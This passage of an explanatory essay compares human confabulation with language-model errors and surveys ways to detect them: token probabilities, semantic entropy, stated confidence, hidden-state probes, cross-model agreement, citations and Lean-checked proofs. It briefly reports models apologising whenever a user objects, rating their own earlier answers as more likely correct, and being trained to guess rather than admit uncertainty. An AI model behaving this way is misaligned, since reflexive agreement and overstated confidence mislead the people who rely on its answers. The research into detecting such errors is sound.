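"People do it too" can mean that people behave in the same way, that the same process produces the errors, or that a reviewer faces the same danger. The evidence for similar behaviour is good, but it mostly concerns what people say about themselves. The memory patients invented parts of their own past, and Dean misremembered his own conversations. The split-brain patient, the shoppers and the people choosing faces invented reasons. None of the studies found a healthy expert who made up a fact in their own field, such as a court case complete with page numbers, and sincerely believed it. Experts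 do get facts wrong, but de Boer and colleagues conclude that current models' errors often "resemble pathological rather than everyday human mistakes".

The comparison is much stronger for explanations, which reviewers routinely rely on. A supervisor may ask a junior doctor why she ruled out a diagnosis and feel reassured by a clear answer. The experiments on choice suggest that she could answer just as clearly even if the reason she gave had played no part in her decision. Her explanation may still be worth checking as an argument, but its fluency is poor evidence of how she reached the decision.

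### Is the process the same?

De Boer and colleagues develop the parallel at length, but they place it mainly in behaviour and call the mechanisms "fundamentally different". A confabulating patient has lost part of a system that normally keeps track of memories of their own life. A language model has no life to remember, and it produces true and false sentences by the same steps. Bentley and Naughtin (2023), in *Both humans and AI hallucinate*, add that people guess partly to save mental effort, which isn't why a model fills gaps.

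Some human and model errors look alike. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Leading questions can also mislead both. Eyewitnesses asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" may remember broken glass that wasn't there, and a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism may offer an explanation, even though they don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions, because developers' training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This similarity in incentives could hold even if brains and models had nothing else in common.

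The process matters to a reviewer because it affects where the errors occur. A colleague who works from memory is most likely to get old details and topics outside their specialty wrong, and someone who knows the colleague can guess which details and topics those are. A model may get a detail wrong that any specialist would get right. Amodei concedes this in his remark about "more surprising ways", and surprising errors are harder to look for.

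### Is a reviewer in the same danger?

The evidence doesn't support the neat contrast many people assume, in which an honest expert gives way when a reviewer questions them again and a model doesn't. Pantsar and Fabry quote a definition of confabulation under which people may maintain their claims even against counterarguments. When researchers suggested to shoppers that an item's position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

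Other people do back down. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of adolescents objected when a swap happened, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed one. Some may have said so only because the later question hinted at a trick, but the result suggests that a second, more direct question can bring out doubts that people didn't raise at first.

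Models also back down when challenged. Pantsar and Fabry note that ChatGPT often apologises when a user tells it that it was wrong. But if a model apologises whenever anyone objects, whether or not it was wrong, the apology is no more help in identifying errors than a notice under every answer. A reviewer can instead ask the model the same question in a new conversation, where the first answer can't influence the second. This doesn't work with a colleague, who will usually remember what they said and stick to it.

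A model that makes fewer errors than an expert isn't necessarily safer, either. Suppose an expert gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and, as in the earlier example, hedges on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A reviewer who checks the 20 hedged answers finds 12 errors and misses 8. If a model gets only 10 answers wrong but gives no cues, the reviewer has to check 20 at random, which finds 2 errors on average and also misses 8. The final document is no more accurate, even though the model made half as many mistakes. But if the expert's hedges were as uninformative as the hesitations in the choice experiments, 20 checks would miss 16 of the expert's errors on average, and the reviewer would be much better off with the model.

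## The view that the model's own doubt can be measured and shown

People who build measurement tools accept that a model's prose often lacks error cues, but they argue that the cues exist inside the system and that software can read them. In the earlier treaty example, a program could have saved the 0.25 probability the model gave to 1658 and used it to highlight the year or start a search for the right date.

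The argument depends on a model's internal numbers changing enough when it guesses to separate wrong answers from right ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature in 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues report enough success at this to conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested. They want developers to use the measurements to withhold doubtful answers, look up more information or warn the user, though whether such warnings help people is a separate question.

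### Reading the token probabilities

A program that runs a model can save the probability of each token as the model writes it. To get the probability of a whole sentence, the program multiplies these together. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, so a long sentence looks doubtful just because it is long. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the N tokens in the sentence:

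score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Both sentences now score ln 0.9, or about −0.105. Farquhar and colleagues say this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the treaty sentence has nine tokens, and the model gave the year a probability of 0.25 and each of the other eight tokens 0.99. The average, converted back into a probability, is 0.85. A sentence with no doubtful facts would look less reliable if every token had a probability of 0.80 because the wording could have gone several ways.

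A low token probability may not reflect doubt about the facts. A model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "The" 0.35 and "It's" 0.25. All three lead to an answer that names Paris, so the probability is split between different wordings of the same fact. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and uncertainty about a fact is only one reason text might be unpredictable.

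Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, avoid much of this problem by asking short factual questions and looking at a single token, the first one that carries part of the answer. They skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They then take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, scale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100, where H = −Σ p ln p

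The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. This works for names and places because the first token usually commits the model to one answer. It would be little use for a paragraph that begins with "The" and has a mistake in its fourth line.

The true-or-false method that Steyvers and colleagues used, which researchers call *P(True)*, also reads a single token.

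### Asking the same question several times

SelfCheckGPT, a method that Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, measures how much a model's original answer disagrees with several others sampled from the same model. If the original dates a treaty to 1658 and the others give four different years, the date is suspect.

One simple way to compare answers is to count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a version that pools the original answer with the samples and estimates how common each word is:

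p(word) = (count of the word + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

Suppose an answer and its ten samples contain 200 words in total, 40 of them distinct. A king's name that appears once in each of the eleven texts scores 12/240, or 0.05. A year that appears only once, in the original answer, scores 2/240, or about 0.008, so the year is more likely to be invented. The method also counts words with very similar meanings together, so that a synonym doesn't count as a disagreement. But word counts can't distinguish "France defeated Spain" from "Spain defeated France".

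Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing whole answers:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with sampling turned on. It also answers once at a low temperature, and this is the answer under test.
2. A second language model compares the sampled answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and scales the totals so that they sum to 1. If it can't see the probabilities, it uses the share of answers in each group instead, which works about as well.
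4. It then calculates the entropy, where P(c) is the figure for group c:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If ten answers split four, three, two and one among four meanings, the groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If nine answers agree and one differs, the total is about 0.33. Ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30, and ten identical answers give 0, even if they are wrong.

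The software can also group answers wrongly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Measuring semantic entropy takes more steps for a longer text, because a model that writes the same biography twice may cover the person's family one time and career the next. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. The average separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

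### Asking the model how confident it is

Verbalised confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since any user can ask for it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to ask. The model can give one number along with its answer, list its two best answers with a probability for each, or spread 100% over all the candidates, including "None of the above". The paper warns that with a single number, the model can focus on the answer it already prefers. Listing the alternatives makes the model divide the probability among them.

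A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions and asked for their confidence in each of the four options in turn. They presented each option either as the model's own earlier response or as the user's answer. On average, the models gave the same answer a higher confidence when it appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when they gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

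Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Across methods, the totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers seemed to come from the user, and from 198% to 315% when the answers seemed to come from the model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying a model's answer into a new message as if the user had written it, then asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This improves calibration, which post-training tends to damage. It is weaker evidence that confidence can be used to find errors, because the researchers generally saw no clear separation between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Lowering the confidence of every answer by 20 points, for example, could improve calibration without changing which answers a reviewer should check first.

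### Probes of internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small program that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and save the hidden states from one layer. They then fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A standard formula turns the sum into a probability:

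probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are their weights and b is a constant.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains that a probe can read the hidden state before the model starts its answer or after it has finished. Reading it beforehand would let a system decline a question instead of answering it badly. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe that averages hidden states over the whole answer. It takes them from a second model that only reads the text, so the probe can check answers from a commercial model that outsiders can't look inside.

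Unlike the other methods, probes need labelled examples. To check answers about tax law, for instance, a company may first have to collect many tax answers and find out which are wrong.

### How well the methods find errors

Farquhar and colleagues compared four methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On AUROC, the measure of discrimination, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, entropy without grouping answers by meaning 0.691, and a simple probe 0.687. The author's hedges in the report's first example scored 0.75, so semantic entropy would have been a slightly better guide on this test.

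The average hides a lot of variation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the method on one of the same small models and got scores from 0.665 to 0.831 on five question sets. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy scored about 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, where following it would have been slightly worse than choosing at random. A developer can't assume that a published score will hold for new kinds of questions.

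Methods that need less computation now match semantic entropy on short questions. Gabriel and Wang tested three small models on 2,000 trivia questions. Their first-token method scored 0.820 on average, compared with 0.793 for a method that measures how well eleven answers agree in meaning. They describe the two as matching because the first-token method was clearly better in only three of six comparisons. Combining them raised the score by only about 0.02, which suggests that repeated sampling mostly recovers information already in the first token.

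Verbalised confidence did worse in the same test, scoring 0.700. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, it scored 0.58 on the dataset where semantic entropy scored 0.70. It also scored about 0.58 in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text.

Probes have the highest recent scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report a score of 0.952 for a simple probe on models of similar size. They found that almost all of the useful signal lay in a single direction in the hidden states, and that detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on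 HaluEval-QA.

Scores that close to perfect deserve some suspicion. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval on request, so a probe may be detecting signs of deliberate invention that ordinary mistakes don't have. Lee and colleagues also limit their claims to their controlled set-up of paired examples. When Farquhar and colleagues trained their probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its accuracy fell. The jump from 0.687 in 2024 to over 0.9 in 2026 probably reflects easier tests as well as better probes.

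Most of these experiments used small open models and short factual questions. They provide less evidence about a ten-page report from a leading commercial model, where the mistake may be in how the report combines correct facts.

### Errors that a model repeats

These methods' main weakness is that they miss wrong answers that a model gives every time. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are and whether methods other than sampling can find them.

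In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and tested each method separately on these errors and on those where the answers varied. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
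|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. It can score below 0.5, since some right answers vary slightly between samples and so look more doubtful than the wrong ones. The drop in the other methods is more informative, because it suggests that a consistent error resembles knowledge inside the model as well as in its answers, although probes still detect some difference.

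Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Most of the errors that remain in a larger model may therefore be the kind that sampling can't find.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, October 2026) measured that share for two more recent models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three of them built from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the text, translating it or adding irrelevant details, and made three variants for each type of change. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high.

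The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 cases, and 1,213 of those errors (60%) were in the high-consistency group. In 77.7% of the 1,213, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold barely helped. Consistent errors made up 5.24% of all cases at a threshold of 0.8, and still made up 5.05% when the researchers required perfect consistency. (Each question appears once for every type of change, so these are not 1,213 different questions.)

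Inconsistency was still a useful cue. A reviewer who checked all 2,378 cases in the low-consistency group would find 801 errors, compared with about 207 in the same number of cases chosen at random. In the earlier formula, w was 40% and r was 7%. The other 20,792 cases looked reliable, but about one in 17 was wrong, and asking the same model again would do little to find which.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much higher error rate on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was about as accurate.

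Part of that agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the models still chose D too rarely, wherever the right answer was. A few of the questions may also have had faulty answer keys. Ding didn't test OpenAI's reasoning models, which might do better. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers to 28%.

### Comparing different models

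When a model repeats a mistake, a different model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also added a probe that read a second model's hidden states, which raised scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Later studies found more overlap. In the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. Comparing models can still expose an error that only one of them makes, though not one that both make, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't detect consistent errors is too strong as a general rule.

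Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of the science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. In Zerhoudi (2026), *Wrong Together*, six models predicted how people in 12 countries had answered survey questions. Disagreement between the models helped identify bad predictions, but 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, so disagreement couldn't reveal that part. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which may be why they often share mistakes.

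Some developers therefore use agreement only as a first filter. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) had a model estimate the nutrients in foods several times. They then checked that the figures were consistent with one another, for example that the parts of a nutrient added up to its total, and searched the web when a figure failed. On 30 ingredients, the median of the repeated answers had a typical error of 31.9%, which the extra checks reduced to 10.1%.

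### Cost and access

Semantic entropy with ten samples takes about eleven times as much computation as a single answer, plus the computation needed to compare meanings. With five samples, it takes about six times as much. For the 150 biography claims, the method needed at least 450 extra answers. Sampling can stop early when the answers agree, and in Ding's simulation this cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without increasing errors. Izzard and colleagues spent about $1 on each ingredient.

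The other methods need much less computation. The first-token method uses numbers that the model computes anyway, and verbalised confidence takes only a few extra words. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while writing the answer took 4.3 seconds. A probe that uses a second model takes longer, because that model has to read the whole text first.

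The methods that need little computation often aren't available to people outside the company that runs the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which explains how to use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, says that the compatibility service ignores requests for probabilities. The service also returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests.

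Google's position is less clear. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models. This is one user's experience, not a statement from Google.

Developers who use these services can still sample repeatedly, ask for a stated confidence or have an open model read the answer. Anyone who runs an open model can use all the methods. The companies that run the closed models already have the probabilities and hidden states, so they could score every answer with little extra computation and display the score.

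## The view that claims should be checked however they sound

Most methods of measuring a model's uncertainty fail to detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. People who hold the fourth view would rather check the answer against something outside the model. They think tone is a poor safeguard against error, whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. They also think an answer should come with something a reader can check, such as a source, a calculation, code to run or a formal proof.

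In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) call an answer with links *verifiable* if the links fully support every statement it makes about the outside world and each link supports the statement it follows. They borrow the term from Wikipedia's rules for editors. Even a statement as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic" needs a link, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A verifiable statement can still be false if the linked page is wrong, but the reader can see where it came from.

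### A proof that needs no trust in its author

Mathematics has the strongest checks. In November 2026, an AI system settled an old question about linear programming, the problem of maximizing something, such as profit, within limits such as a budget. The limits define a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and the best answer lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way to find that corner, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

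Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions always has a route of at most n − d edges between any two corners. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and three edges are enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it left open a weaker claim, the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*. Under this conjecture, the number of edges needed is never more than some polynomial in n and d, perhaps n²d.

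The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010. Expert opinion was no guide to the answer, since some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its internal models, which runs to 57 pages according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, believed the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate from Lean.

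Lean is a programming language for proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already checked. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof. A human referee might let "it is easy to see that" pass if the author seemed competent, but in Lean the author has to fill in the missing steps. An article in Scientific American about another OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, describes Lean certification as all but guaranteeing that a proof is correct.

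*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still need to check what the formal statement of a machine-checked proof means. If the author has defined "polyhedron" wrongly, the proof checker Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

The certificate also doesn't cover what people say about the result. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest polyhedron in the construction as 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, but attributes that number to "the robot". Huiberts also thinks the result has little practical importance, because real simplex software uses tricks that the conjecture ignores. Lean can't check that opinion, so a reader has to rely on Huiberts's expertise.

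Even in mathematics, many AI results lack this check. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 of the company's AI-written papers as of October 7. A badge marks the groups of papers that have a Lean version, and the catalogue includes OpenAI's warning that some of the other results "could have issues". Readers can use the badge rather than the prose to decide which papers to trust.

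### Questions with weaker checks, or none

Code is the next best case for checking, because anyone can run it. But a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the wrong one for 1900. A reader can also redo a calculation, but has to check the figures that went into it separately.

The only way to check most facts is to find a source and read it, which takes judgment as well as time. A quick search for the real decision that the Delaware lawyers miscited would have confirmed only that the case existed.

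Many everyday questions have no decisive check. A person who asks whether to take a job can verify the salary and the commute, but no source or program can confirm the recommendation. The same is true of forecasts and of advice on which of two reasonable treatments would suit a particular patient. Checking each sentence of a summary also won't reveal what the summary left out.

### Whether the links support the answer

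Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, four search engines that wrote answers with links. In February and March 2023, they asked each one 1,450 questions, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They paid 34 people to rate the answers and compare them with the linked pages.

The answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, but the links fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Only 74.5% of the links supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat lowered the 51.5% figure, with full support for just 11.1% of its sentences, compared with an average of about 65% for the other three systems.

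The engines that people found more useful tended to have less accurate links. Bing Chat had the lowest rating for usefulness, 4.34, and the highest share of accurate links, 89.5%. YouChat had the highest rating, 4.62, and the lowest share, 63.6%. The correlation across the four engines was −0.96, though adding a fifth engine could easily change it.

Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it linked to. The copied sentences were supported by the links but didn't answer the question. An engine that departs further from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but it can also make more unsupported claims.

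Three years of development may have improved these engines' figures. Newer audits also test links more strictly. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a method that splits each answer into small claims, compares each claim with the cited page, and rates the page's credibility. This identifies claims whose supporting source is unreliable.

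### What links do for readers

Even accurate links are useful only if they help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

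| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, raised agreement with right ones.

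This is the best evidence that sources help, but the improvement was small. Participants who saw links alone agreed with right answers only 5 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw links alone, but they also rejected more right answers than when they saw links with an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, showing both would produce more correct answers overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

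Kim and colleagues also found an error cue in the text itself. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 right ones did. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones. Anyone can look for contradictions without opening a link, but most participants either missed them or agreed anyway. The researchers had told ChatGPT to justify the wrong answers, so contradictions may be more common or less common in its ordinary mistakes.

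### Who opens the links

The most common objection to this view is that people won't check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even participants who opened a link got the question right only 37% of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. Those who didn't open one got it right 24% of the time, and some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

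In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking easier by putting a button that opened a Google search next to a chatbot. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot, which was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people opened web pages without AI answers for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants reached only about 1% of these pages through links in the chatbot's answers.

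Yazan and colleagues found no detectable increase in checking when the chatbot was wrong. How far participants trusted chatbots in general mattered more. In the earlier formula, w and r were about equal, so whatever prompted people to check didn't lead them to the errors.

People who opened more ordinary web pages didn't give more correct answers either, although those who consulted other AI tools did. The researchers had built the questions around misleading search results, which made web searches less useful than usual. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot sometimes named a type of mosquito instead of the right answer, a tigress. Checking probably works better on questions that aren't designed to make it fail.

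Reminders don't seem to solve the problem. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that prompts to verify an answer didn't make people more likely to do so, and that credible sources made them less likely to check. That is reasonable if the source supports the claim, but a false claim with a respectable link may get less scrutiny than one with no link.

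Links can make readers trust a false claim more. According to *Just Checking* (2025), Li and Aral found that citations raised people's trust in AI text even when the citations were wrong or made up. An answer with three irrelevant links may well be more dangerous than the same answer with none. Kim and colleagues' participants had good links, so their results don't show what happens with bad ones.

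Requiring people to check may work better than reminding them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives as an example the false claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a chattier version of the assistant and found it more credible. Participants also saw either no checking option, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to press before going on.

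Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and the icon alone didn't lower it. Nearly half of participants checked when they had the choice. Requiring people to press the button could reach the others, but this experiment can't show whether that would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the assistant's information was false and a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

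### Putting the evidence next to the text

Software could show people the evidence if they won't look for it themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who described the fluency trap, designed a sidebar that shows how much support a text has, with messages such as "5/5 claims verified". They asked 81 people to rate three short texts each on a scale from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual).

Without a label or sidebar, participants gave false texts an average of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. With a "Made with AI" banner, the averages were 5.04 for false texts and 6.70 for true ones. With the sidebar, they were 3.93 and 8.08, by far the widest separation. (All the false texts with a sidebar were about matcha tea, so the topic may explain part of the low rating.)

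But the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right. They also built software to calculate the score, using this formula:

score = (1 − I) × tanh(S / 5)

The software splits a text into claims and searches the web for each one. It weights each search result by multiplying the website's reputation (from 0.1 to 1) by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that the result contains. It adds up the weights for each claim, raises each total to the power of 1.2, and adds these together to get S. It then applies the tanh function to S / 5 to get a number between 0 and 1. It also samples five answers and calculates I, the share of pairs that contradict each other.

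Suppose a text makes two claims, and three trusted pages fully match each of them. Each claim contributes 3^1.2, or about 3.7, to S, and the text scores 0.90 if the samples agree. Suppose the text also makes an invented claim that no page supports. This claim neither raises nor lowers S, so the score stays at 0.90 if the samples still agree. A high score therefore doesn't show that every sentence has support.

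Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, and it scored an AUROC of 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. The web evidence on its own scored 0.470. They point out that many web pages can support a popular misconception. The experiment with readers therefore shows what a perfect display could achieve, and their software is far from providing one.

More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that matches each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows claims in the papers that the answer omitted. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the tool, but they didn't add, delete or replace more characters in its text.

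Participants had limited time and found the tool cluttered. The study was also small enough to miss a modest effect, and more editing doesn't always improve a draft. But the results suggest that a reader can become more suspicious of a draft and still change little in it.

### What checking costs

The other main objection is that checking can take as much time as the AI was supposed to save. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Checking a report with 200 claims would take more than three hours at one extra minute per claim, and many claims take longer.

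Supporters can reply that the time is worth spending when mistakes are expensive. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < chance of an error × cost of missing it

The earlier author gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If each missed error later takes an hour to fix, an unchecked answer adds an average of 6 minutes of repair time. Without any cues, a reviewer should therefore check every answer if a check takes 2 minutes and none if it takes 10. If the author hedges as before, 6 of the 15 hedged answers are wrong, so the average rises to 24 minutes for each hedged answer and falls below 3 for each of the other 85. If a check takes 10 minutes, the reviewer should now check only the hedged answers. If it takes 2 minutes, the reviewer should still check everything, so the hedges make no difference.

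Error cues are most valuable when checking is slow. They are nearly irrelevant when a computer can do the checking, as the proof checker Lean does for mathematics and automatic tests do for code. For prose, an AI tool could quote the supporting passage beside each claim to save the reader from searching for it. Where checks remain slow, "check everything" is poor advice, because someone with 200 claims and one afternoon still needs a way to choose which to check first.

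A source can also be useful when its first reader ignores it, because someone else may look it up, as the opposing lawyers did in the Delaware case. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's sources, but someone who privately asks a chatbot about ginger and cancer has to check the answer alone.

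## How well human signs of doubt predict error

People who think AI has taken away useful error cues assume that human signs of doubt predicted error well. In the earlier 100-answer example, the hedging rates for wrong and right answers differed by 50 percentage points, but that figure didn't come from an experiment.

For a hesitation to help a reviewer, the speaker has to feel less sure when wrong, and then has to show it. Suppose a speaker feels doubt about 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Suppose the speaker also hesitates 60% of the time when in doubt and 20% of the time when not. Hesitations then come with 40% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones. If hesitation depends only on doubt, the two gaps multiply:

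w − r = (doubt when wrong − doubt when right) × (hesitation when in doubt − hesitation when sure)

Here both gaps are 40 points, so the gap linking hesitation to error is 0.4 × 0.4, or only 16 points. An experiment that compares hesitation with doubt, rather than with error, can therefore make hesitation look more useful to a reviewer than it is.

### Pauses, fillers and rising tones

In their classic 1993 experiment, Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked people 40 factual questions aloud, then had them rate how sure they were that they would recognise each right answer in a list. Psychologists call this rating the *feeling of knowing*. *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003) summarises the results. When people had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly, used a rising tone more often and added more fillers such as "uh". But when they said "I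 don't know", they responded faster if their feeling of knowing was weaker.

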